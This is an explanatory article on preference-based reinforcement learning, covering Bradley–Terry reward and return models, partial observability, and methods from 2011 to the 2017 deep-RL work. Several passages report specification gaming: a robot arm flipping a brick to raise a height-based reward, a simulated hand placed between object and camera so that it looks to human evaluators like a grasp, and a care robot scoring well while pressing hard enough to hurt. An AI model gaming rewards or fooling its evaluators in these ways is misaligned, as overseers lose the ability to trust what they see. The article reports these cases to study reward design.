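# Preference-based reinforcement learning with learned return models

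## How comparisons can stand in for a reward function

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a computer agent from judgements of the form "this behaviour is better than that one". Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule written in advance that scores everything the agent does. In the preference-based version, a person, or a program standing in for one, compares pairs of behaviours. A statistical model fitted to these comparisons gives each behaviour a score, and the agent learns to behave in ways that score well. The best-known related method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to tune chatbots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats RLHF as the wider category because it also includes corrections, ratings and advice in plain language, but acknowledges that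 researchers often use the two names interchangeably.

### The loop, and the trouble with rewards

A reinforcement learning agent acts in steps. At each step it is in some state, a description of the situation that holds everything relevant to what can happen next. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy. Over an episode the rewards add up to the return:

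G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Values below 1 make later rewards count for less, and with γ = 1 the return is a plain sum. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over randomness in the environment and the policy. This set-up is called a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and a Markov reward depends only on these too.

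The theory takes the reward as given, but in practice somebody has to write it, which can be hard even for a task that a toddler can do. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) tried to train a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and press it onto another. The state held the angles and speeds of the joints and the positions of the bricks, an action set the speeds of nine joints, and an episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The obvious reward is 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. With that reward the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never stack the bricks and so almost never produce a reward to learn from.

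The team therefore rewarded intermediate steps as well, giving 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 cm off the table, and 1 for stacking it. In one new failure, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because stacking meant losing the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward. In another, the arm flipped the brick over. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that the reward tracked the height of the brick's bottom face, which flipping raises without any lifting. The arm mastered the whole task from the ordinary starting position only after the team added further reward terms that varied smoothly with distance.

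The Lego problem also occurs in research on self-driving cars. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) took published reward functions and computed the return of two imaginary drives, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions for which they could do this calculation gave the crash the higher return.

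Practice and expertise help less than one might hope. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simple game of landing a craft between two flags. All of them could see which of two landings an expert preferred, for 15 pairs, and what return their own weights gave each landing. Those who had only this changed their weights about 50 times on average, and agents trained on the results touched down on the pad in 20% of attempts. The others also saw a single score for how well their weights agreed with the expert's preferences, and their agents reached 63%. The groups had five and six members, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. (The 20% has a standard error of 20 points, which is what one full success and four complete failures would give.)

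Language models can now write reward functions, revising the code after each round of training, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes their rewards as typically far better than human-written ones. In the same benchmark study, a simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while at one point pressing on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. On two tasks in which a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained policies earned over three quarters of the available reward, and the study's two raters found all nine unnatural. Automation has made rewards easier to write, but a person still has to look at the behaviour to find out whether a reward captures what its designer wanted.

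### From judgements to numbers

Anyone can rank a parked car above a crashed one, but hardly anyone could say how many points to deduct for a collision relative to those awarded for a kilometre of progress. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, cite experiments in which people found relative judgements easier than absolute ones and gave more consistent answers. One reason is that absolute judgements depend on a scale the judge has to keep in mind, and such scales drift.

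A trajectory is the full sequence of states (or observations) and actions in one episode. A segment is a continuous stretch of a trajectory, which a person might watch as a short clip. A query is a request for a judge to compare two trajectories or two segments. The answer is a pairwise preference, written A ≻ B when the judge prefers A.

To get from preferences to scores, nearly all the research uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden score and that the chance of preferring one item over another depends only on the difference between their scores. With the return G as the score:

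P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(A) − G(B))))

If two trajectories have equal returns, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. As the gap in returns grows, the probability that the one with the higher return is preferred rises towards 100% along an S-shaped logistic curve. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought the approach to deep neural networks, compares this model to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

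Fitting the model means choosing scores under which the judge's actual answers were likely. For each query let y be 1 if the judge preferred the first item and 0 if the second, and let P be the probability that the current scores give to the first. The cross-entropy loss is

L = −Σ [ y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P) ]

and training adjusts the scores to make L small. Suppose a judge sees the same two trajectories, A and B, many times and picks A in 73.1% of cases. If the model scores them equally, P is 0.5 and the average loss per query is 0.693. Widening the gap in A's favour lowers the loss until P reaches 0.731, where the average is 0.582. Past that point the 26.9% of contrary answers cost more than the others save. The minimum lies exactly where the predicted frequency matches the observed one.

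That match makes it possible to calculate differences in return from preference frequencies, by inverting the formula to get the logarithm of the odds. For A against B, the difference is ln(0.731/0.269), which is 1. If the judge also prefers B to C 88.1% of the time, B's return is higher than C's by ln(0.881/0.119), or 2. A's return is therefore 3 higher than C's, and the model predicts that A will beat C in about 95% of comparisons, although nobody has yet compared the two. If the judge instead preferred A to C only 80% of the time, no set of returns would fit all three frequencies, and the Bradley–Terry assumption would be wrong for that judge.

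The judge's inconsistency provides information about the distances between returns. A judge who never erred would pick A over B every time and B over C every time, which reveals only their order. The distances matter when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a robot can have B for certain or take a gamble with even odds of A and C. If the returns of A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0, the gamble is worth 1.5 on average and the robot should take B. If they are 3, 1 and 0, the order is the same but the gamble is the better choice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result that noiseless rankings can contain too little information to find the best policy in an environment with chance, while noisy answers of the Bradley–Terry form contain enough. Recovering the distances this way depends on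 the exact form of the noise. The formula above also fixes the unit, so that a one-point difference in return means the judge prefers the better option 73.1% of the time. Many papers multiply the difference by a constant β to allow for more or less consistent judges, and unless β is known, the data determine the returns only up to that scale.

### Scoring a step or scoring a trajectory

Nothing so far requires the scores of A, B and C to be sums of rewards, and each could be scored as a whole. A learning system might therefore fit either a reward model, which scores a single step of behaviour, or a return model, which scores a whole trajectory or segment. Adding up a reward model's outputs gives a return model, but a return model's score need not be a sum of scores for individual steps.

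Bewley and colleagues learn rewards in two separate stages. They first use the comparisons to fit one number to each trajectory as a whole. They then use a decision tree to group similar steps and give each group a reward based on the trajectories its steps came from. Most other systems merge these stages and train a reward model directly, by putting the sum of its outputs into the Bradley–Terry formula. Terminology in the literature is loose. Knox and colleagues call the trajectory-level score a "utility function" because, they remark, "return function" is not a common concept.

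The distinction matters because comparisons of complete trajectories pin down the two objects to different degrees. Take a two-step version of the Lego task, with A, B and C as the only possible trajectories, no discounting, and two ways of paying for them:

| Trajectory | Late-paying reward | Early-paying reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: grasp the brick, then stack it | 0, then 3 | 2, then 1 | 3 |
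| B: leave the brick, then wait | 0, then 2 | 0, then 2 | 2 |
| C: grasp the brick, then drop it | 0, then 0 | 2, then −2 | 0 |

The two reward functions assign different values to nearly every step that involves the brick. One gives no reward for a grasp, while the other gives 2 and subtracts it later. Because the sums over each trajectory are equal, both functions predict the same frequency for every comparison, and more queries about complete trajectories would not distinguish them. Comparisons also cannot determine the overall level of the returns. Adding 5 to the reward for the first step of every trajectory changes the returns to 8, 7 and 5 but leaves the differences between them unchanged.

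Skalse and colleagues show that, on the transitions the agent can reach, this is the full extent of the ambiguity. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, with 0 for states where the episode has ended and one common value for all starting states. Changing the reward of every step from state s to state s′ by

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

is called potential shaping. Along a trajectory each intermediate Φ appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels, so that only the constant from the start survives. In the table, Φ is 2 when the arm holds the brick and 0 otherwise. The proof also runs the other way. Suppose two rewards give returns that differ by the same constant on every possible trajectory. Take any reachable state and one way of getting there. Whatever happens next, the total discrepancy is the same, and so is the part built up on the way, which means that the discrepancy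 over the remainder cannot depend on how the agent continues. It belongs to the state alone, and it serves as Φ. Rewards on transitions that the agent can never reach stay entirely open.

None of this affects which policy is best. A policy's value is its expected return, so adding a constant to every trajectory's return raises or lowers every policy's value by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Suppose the arm stacks a grasped brick with probability p and drops it otherwise. Under the late reward, grasping has an expected return of 3p. Under the early reward, it has an expected return of 2 + p − 2(1 − p), which is also 3p. Either way, the arm should grasp the brick when p exceeds two thirds and otherwise leave it alone. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) conclude more generally in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that when everything is observed, comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry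 model completely determine the optimal policy.

Comparing fragments of trajectories would narrow down the reward function further. A judge who adds up rewards and sees only the opening steps of A and B would be indifferent if the reward comes late, but would choose the grasp 88.1% of the time if it comes early. Using comparisons of fragments of every length, including single steps and empty fragments, Skalse and colleagues recover the reward exactly for all possible transitions. This result assumes that people judge a fragment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it. On a rival account, they judge it by regret, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best available.

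These theorems assume unlimited data, in which a judge has answered every query often enough to reveal the exact frequency of each answer. Real data sets are finite, so a fitted model's estimates for most trajectories depend on their resemblance to the few that were judged. The guarantee also holds only for one environment. If the arm is moved to a workbench where it can reach new objects, the old comparisons don't constrain the reward for touching them.

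### When something is out of sight

The standard model of an agent that can't observe everything is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds to an MDP a set of possible observations and an observation kernel P(o | s), which gives the probability of each observation o in each state s. The environment still moves from state to state, but the agent receives only the observations. Different states can produce the same observation, so a single observation may not be enough to act on.

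What the agent can do is keep a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything it has observed so far. After taking action a and observing o, it updates the belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Suppose the arm has no view of its own fingers and, after they close, the probability that they hold the brick is 50%. A touch sensor fires 90% of the time when they hold it and 20% of the time when they do not. If the sensor fires, the probability rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. A belief can also assign probabilities to whole sequences of states, which is the form needed for someone who judges a trajectory after it ends.

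In preference-based learning, either the agent or the judge may lack information, and a further difficulty can arise even when neither does. Papers on "partial observability" do not always make clear which of these cases they address.

Suppose the judge can see the state but the agent cannot. For example, a person watches a robot arm from a good angle, while the arm has only its touch sensor. The comparisons are as informative as before, and the unknown constant is as harmless, because it still shifts all policies equally. But the policy has to act on the history of observations or on a belief about the state. The learned score may also need that history or belief if it has to work from the agent's observations. Christiano and colleagues note in passing that in a general partially observable environment the reward could depend on the whole sequence of observations, and that a recurrent neural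 network, which carries a memory from step to step, could represent it.

With a judge who cannot see the state, the data themselves change. Krakovna and colleagues recount the case of a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object and ended up hovering between it and the camera, where it looked to the human evaluator like a successful grasp. Lang and colleagues model such a judge as forming a belief about what happened and comparing expected returns under that belief:

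P(o₁ ≻ o₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(E[G | o₁] − E[G | o₂])))

Here o₁ and o₂ are the two sequences of observations that the judge saw. If a grasp is worth 3 and a miss 0, and the judge is 90% sure of a grasp when the hand is in front of the object, the video counts as 2.7 whether or not the hand is holding anything. When a real grasp and a fake one look identical, the judge will pick each equally often, however many times the query is repeated, and even an agent that sees the scene perfectly has no reason to prefer the real one.

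The remaining difficulty can arise even when both parties observe everything, because the judge's standard may depend on earlier events that the current state does not record. Suppose the robot has to pass the brick through a scanner before stacking it, and the state consists only of the positions of the arm and bricks. Scanning and then stacking has a return of 1, while scanning alone, stacking alone and doing neither each have a return of 0. No Markov reward can produce these returns. If everything else in the episode has zero reward, the returns for scanning alone and stacking alone force the rewards for a scan and a stack to be 0, so the two together cannot make 1. Because the return is history-dependent, the solution is to add memory rather than give either party a better camera. The memory can be in the return model or in the state, where a single extra bit for "already scanned" makes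 the reward Markov again. The policy needs that bit too, because whether the robot should stack the brick depends on whether it has scanned it.

People confuse these cases because the bit, when left out of the state, looks just like a hidden variable of a POMDP, even though everyone present saw the scan. The missing variable can also be part of the judge's own state. Lang and colleagues assume a judge whose standard stays fixed, and contrast this with a 2024 model by Kausik and colleagues, in which the judge's choices depend on an unobserved "reward-state" that changes over time, as a mood does.

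## Scoring whole behaviours from rankings, 2011 to 2016

Two research groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. One, at Université Paris-Sud, fitted a score to a robot's behaviour over a whole episode and used it to search for better behaviour. The other, in Marburg and Darmstadt, learned to rank the actions available to an agent at a given moment, without scoring whole behaviours. The Paris method is an early return model, and it was already used with robots that could observe only part of their environment's state.

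### A return estimate from the robot's own log

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, had swarms of small robots in mind. The designer of a swarm knows what the group should achieve but usually not what each robot must do to bring it about, and so can neither write a reward for one robot nor demonstrate its task. Simulation is unattractive too, because its cost grows faster than the number of robots and because real robots differ slightly from one another. But a person can still watch two attempts and pick the better one. Preference-based policy learning (PPL) makes do with that, in four repeated steps:

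1. The robot runs a policy for a fixed number of steps in front of the expert.
2. The expert ranks the new behaviour against the earlier ones.
3. A learning-to-rank algorithm fits a "policy return estimate" to the ranking.
4. The robot tries out new policies on its own, scores them with the estimate, and picks one to show next.

PPL bases its estimate on a description of behaviour drawn from the robot's log. The policy's parameters, here the 121 weights of a small neural network, are a poor choice because a tiny change in a weight can turn a robot left instead of right at an obstacle and alter everything that follows. The robots had eight infra-red sensors with a range of 6 cm and two motors, so each step adds ten numbers to the log. The robot keeps a list of typical readings and adds a new one if it differs from every entry by more than a threshold ε in at least one of the ten numbers. PPL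 then describes a behaviour by a vector μ, in which μᵢ is the fraction of steps whose readings lay within ε of entry i. With ε = 0.45 the list stayed below 1,000 entries. No entry includes the robot's position, its distance from the goal or anything else the robot could not measure.

The return estimate is a weighted sum of these fractions, J(μ) = ⟨w, μ⟩. To find the weights, PPL uses a ranking support vector machine, which solves

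minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢⱼ

subject to ⟨w, μᵢ⟩ − ⟨w, μⱼ⟩ ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0

for every pair in which the expert ranked behaviour i above behaviour j. The better behaviour should outscore the worse one by at least 1. The slack ξᵢⱼ measures any shortfall, and C sets its price.

Suppose the list has only two entries, "open floor" and "wall ahead". In behaviour A, the robot spends 60% of its time on open floor and 40% facing a wall. In behaviour B, it spends 20% and 80%. The expert prefers A. If C is high enough to rule out slack, the smallest weights that satisfy the constraint are 1.25 for open floor and −1.25 for a wall, so A scores 0.25 and B scores −0.75. The robot can then calculate, without asking the expert again, that a run with 90% open floor would score 1.0, more than either A or B.

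The target gap is 1 for every pair, however much better the expert found the winner. The gaps between the fitted scores therefore depend partly on the search for small weights, so the scores are less reliable than Bradley–Terry scores for evaluating gambles between good and bad outcomes.

Although PPL learns from whole trajectories, its estimate J is effectively an average of single-step rewards. Each step contributes the weights of the entries that its reading resembles. J therefore can't represent a history-dependent return, such as one that rewards scanning a brick before stacking it. The fractions in μ also omit the order of events, so even a more flexible function of them could not distinguish scanning before stacking from scanning afterwards.

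The expert may watch the whole arena from above, but the fitting procedure receives only the logs and their ranking, not the true state. The robot can therefore compute its own score on board. This works as long as good and bad behaviours leave different traces in the log. If two behaviours produce the same fractions, they get the same score, even if the expert ranked them differently.

To find the next policy, the robot uses an evolution strategy. In each round it makes seven random variations of its current best policy, runs them all and keeps the best according to

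F(μ) = J(μ) + αE(μ)

where E measures how far the set of readings visited differs from that of the most similar earlier demonstration. Without this term the robot would have no reason to explore, because a reading that the expert has never seen has a weight of zero. PPL raises α after a demonstration that improves on its predecessor and lowers it after a failure.

### Results in a maze and with two robots

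PPL is meant for robots without a simulator, but it was tested only in simulation. A synthetic teacher, a program that compares behaviours by a fixed rule, replaced the expert. In the maze task, it ranked a behaviour higher if the robot came closer to the exit or reached it sooner, and declared a tie when the difference was small. The robot's sensors had a range of 6 cm, so every location far from the walls looked the same to them. Over 41 runs, PPL needed 39 demonstrations on average to reach the exit, while a search in which the teacher evaluated every candidate directly needed 140. PPL lost this advantage when the team fitted the return estimate to the network's weights instead of the log.

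In the other robotic task, two robots with identical policies had to explore an arena together. The teacher counted the tiles either robot visited while the two were near each other, but their sensors could hardly distinguish a robot from an obstacle. PPL was about ten times as fast as direct judgement.

These savings are only in the expert's time. In the maze, the robot still ran ten rounds of seven trials between PPL demonstrations, with each trial lasting up to 2,000 steps. The expert also has to make more than one comparison per demonstration, since placing the 39th behaviour in a ranked list of 38 can take six.

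On a 4 × 4 grid, a method based only on novelty did better than PPL at first, finding an optimal policy at about the 20th demonstration rather than the 30th. It did poorly in the maze, where there are far more behaviours to try. The proof that PPL converges covers only a simple chain of N states in which the agent must keep moving right. In this chain, each new candidate has a probability of at least 1/(eN) of going exactly one state further than the best so far, and PPL selects it to show if α is small enough.

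### Choosing what to show

The exploration term in PPL is a rule of thumb. *APRIL* (Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning; Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) replaced it with a criterion based on how useful the expert's answer is likely to be. The expert now only compares each new demonstration with the best one so far, so each comparison yields a single bit of information.

After a few such answers, many different weight vectors w still agree with all of them. Let u be a candidate behaviour and u* the best one so far. The expected utility of selection is

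EUS(u) = E[ max(⟨w, u⟩, ⟨w, u*⟩) ]

averaged over all the weight vectors that remain possible. The maximum is there because the expert can always reject the newcomer and keep u*. Suppose two weight vectors are equally plausible and u* scores 5 under both. A safe candidate scores 5.5 under both, so its EUS is 5.5. A risky one scores 8 under one and 1 under the other. Its average score is only 4.5, but its EUS is (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5, and the robot should show it.

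Averaging over all possible vectors in hundreds of dimensions is too expensive, so APRIL uses two representatives. It solves the ranking problem once on the assumption that the expert will prefer u, which gives w⁺, and once on the assumption that the expert will prefer u*, which gives w⁻. A policy's approximate score is then the average, over the behaviours u it produces, of

⟨w⁺, u⟩ / F(w⁺) + ⟨w⁻, u*⟩ / F(w⁻)

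Here F is the minimum value of the ranking problem. A high value means that few weight vectors fit that answer, so dividing by F is a rough substitute for the answer's probability. This substitute lacks the theoretical guarantees of the exact criterion. In artificial tests with 10 to 100 dimensions, it stayed close to an estimate from 10,000 sampled vectors, but the gap grew with the dimension.

The main experiments compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. In mountain car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, inverse reinforcement learning found an optimal policy after seven iterations on average. In a simulated cancer treatment, it took two. APRIL matched it in both tasks after about 15 yes-or-no comparisons, without the near-perfect demonstration that inverse reinforcement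 learning started from. The answers again came from a program and were never wrong.

### Experts who make mistakes

APRIL's criterion considers only weight vectors that agree with every past answer, so in principle a single mistake by the expert can permanently exclude the right one. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, the team reports that it could not ignore such errors when it tried the approach on a physical robot. It also added a third answer, "neither better nor worse", because sometimes both demonstrations were bad.

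Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Interactive Robot Education*, call the resulting method Interactive Bayesian Policy Search. It starts with all weight vectors equally likely and updates their probabilities after each answer. Let z be the true difference in score between two behaviours. If z exceeds some threshold δ, the expert always picks the better one. Below the threshold, the probability of a correct answer falls in a straight line to 50% at z = 0. Nobody knows δ, so the method treats every value from 0 to a limit M as equally likely. Averaging over these values gives, for differences smaller than M,

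P(correct) = ½ + (z / 2M)(1 + ln(M / z))

The expert has a 67% chance of answering correctly when the difference is M/10, and a 92% chance when it is M/2. This curve resembles the Bradley–Terry model, except that errors become impossible once the difference reaches M. If M is too small, one large mistake by the expert can still rule out the right weights.

The robot was an e-puck, a small wheeled machine with a 52 × 39 pixel camera, and its task was to drive up to a stationary robot whose lights were on. After each demonstration, the expert touched the e-puck's front sensors for "better" or its back sensors for "worse". In all five runs, five answers were enough for the robot to find a policy that reached the target. In one run, the expert mistakenly preferred a behaviour in which the robot spent much less time at the target. The weight for "nothing in sight" then rose above all the others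 and the robot's behaviour got worse, but it recovered after one more answer.

Five answers is very few, but the team had made the problem easier than PPL's. They defined 16 states by hand, from five distances, three directions and "nothing in sight", and gave the robot a model of how its actions would move it between them. The researchers themselves served as the experts.

In a grid-world simulation, the team paired the same fairly reliable synthetic teacher with two agents, one that assumed a reliable expert and one that assumed a poor one. The teacher made more mistakes with the second agent, which drew weaker conclusions from each answer and learned more slowly, so it kept presenting pairs that were hard to tell apart. The number of errors in a data set thus depends on the queries as well as on the person answering them.

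### Ranking actions, and inferring policies directly

*Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011) introduces an algorithm that learns a policy from preferences between actions, without estimating returns. In each of a sample of states, the algorithm runs repeated simulations, called rollouts, of every available action, following the current policy after that action until the episode ends or reaches a time limit. Where one action does significantly better than another, it records a preference between the two for that state. A separate classifier for each pair of actions learns from these preferences. In a new state the classifiers vote, and the new policy takes the action with the most support. The algorithm then repeats the process with the new policy.

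An older version of the algorithm learned only from states in which a single action beat all the others. Such states become rare when there are many similar actions. As the team increased the number of actions from three to 17 on mountain car and a pole-balancing task, the older method succeeded less and less often, while the preference-based one succeeded about as often as before. This shows that comparisons between mediocre actions contain useful information. It does not show that human judgements would work as well, because the program derived its comparisons from numerical rewards.

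The method also requires a simulator that can restart from any chosen state. When a robot doesn't know where it is in a maze, meeting this requirement is much harder than keeping a log.

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) took a different approach in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. They showed the expert short runs of two policies from the same starting state. They assumed the expert had a target policy in mind, and used the expert's preferences to update a probability distribution over what that policy might be. On four benchmark problems, they found that choosing queries actively could be much more efficient than choosing at random.

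Short runs are easier to judge than long ones, and starting from the same state gives neither policy an advantage. But the approach needs a way to start from interesting states. Akrour and colleagues point out that updating it also takes a lot of computation, because working out how closely a policy resembles the runs in a query requires many rollouts of that policy. PPL and APRIL, by contrast, can add an answer with little computation, but they then have to search for a policy that scores well.

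### What is a patient's death worth?

APRIL was tested on a cancer simulation from earlier research on clinical trials, which became the field's standard example for arguing against numerical rewards. Each month the agent chooses a dose of chemotherapy. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity, and a larger tumour and higher toxicity both increase the risk of death.

The original reward function adds or subtracts 5 points each month for a change in toxicity and another 5 for a change in tumour size. It adds 15 when the tumour is gone and gives −60 if the patient dies. The bonuses for four tumour-free months therefore offset the penalty for a death. Nobody can say whether that is the right trade-off, and Cheng and colleagues note that the original researchers found that their results depended strongly on such choices.

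Cheng and colleagues instead rank treatments without assigning numerical trade-offs between death, toxicity and tumour size. A treatment that the patient survives ranks above one in which the patient dies. If the patient survives both, one treatment is better only if it does at least as well on both peak toxicity and final tumour size. All other pairs are incomparable. The team trained a policy on 1,000 simulated patients and tested it on 200 others. No random mixture of fixed doses could match the policy's combination of toxicity and tumour size.

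But the trade-off returns when outcomes depend on chance. The algorithm prefers one action to another if its outcomes win more often in comparisons with the other's. Suppose drug A leaves patients with slightly smaller tumours and slightly less toxicity than drug B, but kills 5% of them, while B kills nobody. A wins 95% of the comparisons, so the algorithm chooses A. A reward function with a large enough penalty for death would favour B. Nothing is wrong with the ranking of individual outcomes, but it doesn't determine how much risk an improvement justifies, and few doctors would accept the risk that counting wins allows.

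Majorities can also run in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, resolve such cycles by counting how many rivals each policy beats. Their method is again an evolution strategy, which only needs to know which few of its current candidates are best. A "race" settles this by running all the candidates repeatedly and estimating how often each beats each other one. After n runs of each of K candidates, the margin of error is

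√( ln(2K²N/δ) / 2n )

where N is the maximum number of runs and δ the permitted probability of a wrong selection. A comparison is settled once its margin excludes 50%. If no two policies are exactly tied and N is large enough, the race selects the right candidates with probability at least 1 − δ. The price is high. With seven candidates, 100 runs and δ = 0.2, the margin is still 23 percentage points, so this basic version settles a comparison only when one policy wins nearly three quarters of the time.

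In one version of the cancer simulation, with parameters that gave patients a better chance of survival, the two preference-based methods earned no more reward than fixed or random doses. Yet more patients survived under them than under any other method, including those trained on the reward. Busa-Fekete and colleagues conclude that the reward does not express the real objective. The experiment shows that even a penalty of −60 was too weak to make survival the priority, but their ranking was defined to put survival first, so this is not evidence that rankings generally lead to better treatment.

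### Three things to learn, and three limits

Akrour and colleagues classify methods by what they learn from preferences: a reward function, a probability distribution over policies, or a score for behaviour. They put Cheng and colleagues' algorithm under reward functions, although it learns only an order of actions in each state. The choice of what to learn affects what can be reused. A ranking of actions depends on the policy the agent would follow afterwards, so the agent has to learn it again as the policy improves. A distribution over policies applies only to the family of policies it covers. A score for behaviour doesn't depend on how the policy is built, so a robot could reuse it with a different controller.

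But the score depended on how well the behaviour was described. PPL's list of readings can grow exponentially as the threshold ε shrinks, and it grows faster when the readings can vary in more independent ways. Ten infra-red and motor values were manageable, but a camera image was not, which is why the e-puck used 16 hand-made states. In *Direct Value Learning*, Meunier, Deguchi and colleagues (2012) did learn from camera images, using 4,800 numbers that counted visual features in small blocks of each picture. To teach one robot to follow another, they started the pair in line, let both drive straight ahead until they drifted apart, and ranked every earlier image above every later one. The resulting controller kept the leader in view for more than 60 steps in about 40% of attempts, but this way of ranking can replace the expert only in tasks where the situation reliably gets worse over time.

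The policies were small as well. APRIL's networks had 37 weights for mountain car and 397 for the cancer task, and the e-puck's policy was a table of 16 entries. Evolution strategies can search spaces of that size by trial and error, but the number of trials would quickly become impractical as the networks grew.

Finally, a comparison of complete trajectories yields very little information for the time it takes. In the maze, an expert would have had to watch up to 2,000 steps to give one verdict, and could not have indicated which part of the run decided it. Akrour and colleagues suggested in 2011 that an expert may like or dislike only a fragment of what the robot did. From 2017, researchers addressed all three limits by training neural networks on comparisons of short clips.

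## Reward networks trained on short clips, from 2017

Christiano and colleagues, working at OpenAI and DeepMind, kept the basic loop of APRIL but changed almost every part of it. They replaced the hand-built description of behaviour with a neural network that reads raw observations, and the evolution strategy with deep reinforcement learning. People compared pairs of video clips lasting one to two seconds instead of ranking whole runs. The new method took about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work, but less than ten times as much human time.

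### Acting, comparing and fitting

Three processes run asynchronously. In the first, the agent acts and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to maximise predicted reward. In the second, the system cuts pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person, who picks the better one, declares a tie or answers "can't tell". In the third, the system trains a reward model r̂(o, a), where o is an observation and a is an action, on the answers collected so far and uses it to update the agent's rewards.

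The network assigns a reward to each step, but the person only compares whole clips. Training adds up the rewards in each clip and fits the totals to the person's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards pairs marked "can't tell". One answer shows only which clip's steps have the higher total reward. But similar steps appear in many clips and get similar rewards from the network, so several hundred answers can be enough to separate the steps that help a clip win from those that don't.

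Even for a very short clip, people needed a moment to work out what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, the time they took grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The team chose the shortest clips in that range, 1.5 seconds for robots and 1.7 seconds (25 steps) for Atari games. A longer clip gave more information per answer but less per frame.

The plain Bradley–Terry model implies that mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap between two clips widens. Since real people go on making some mistakes however obvious the answer, the team assumed that they answer at random 10% of the time:

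P′ = 0.9P + 0.05

Suppose the reward model scores two clips 10 points apart and the person prefers the lower-scoring one. That answer adds about 10 to the loss under the plain formula but about 3 under the corrected one, so a single mistake distorts the rewards much less.

The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own random resample of the answers. The system rescales their outputs and averages them. To choose queries, it draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and shows the person those on which the three networks' predictions differ most. This is cruder than APRIL's criterion, because the predictions may differ on a pair that has no bearing on how the agent should behave.

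Finally, the system shifts the rewards to an average of zero and scales them to a fixed standard deviation. Comparisons of equally long clips do not determine that average. The average would matter if episodes could end early, since a higher one would encourage the agent to prolong the episode. The team had already removed early endings because stopping an episode when the robot falls over reveals part of the task to the agent.

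### Results with robots and Atari games

In the eight robotics tasks, run in the physics simulator MuJoCo, agents balanced one or two pendulums, reached a target with an arm, or controlled one of five simple bodies called Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah and Ant. Contractors answered each query in three to five seconds, so the 700 answers for each task took up to an hour. With 700 answers, agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward in all eight tasks. With 1,400 answers from a synthetic teacher, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward was already positive for behaviour that usually leads to reward later.

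On most tasks, people's answers were between half as useful and just as useful as the synthetic teacher's, but on Ant they were clearly more useful. The instructions for Ant told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which guided learning better than a similar bonus in the true reward. The human results are less firm than the synthetic teacher's because each comes from a single run, and because one of the researchers supplied the answers for Reacher (the arm) and Cheetah.

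Atari games were harder. With 3,300 synthetic answers, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Q\*bert they eventually got near that level, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never matched it. People gave 5,500 answers per game, and these often worked about as well as 40% fewer synthetic answers. In Q\*bert, agents trained by people never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained by people did better than agents trained on the game's own score. Random driving almost never overtakes a car, so it earns almost nothing, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

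The team also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to keep level with the other cars from about 1,300. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing in an Atari run. Saving more human time would therefore not have cut the total cost by much.

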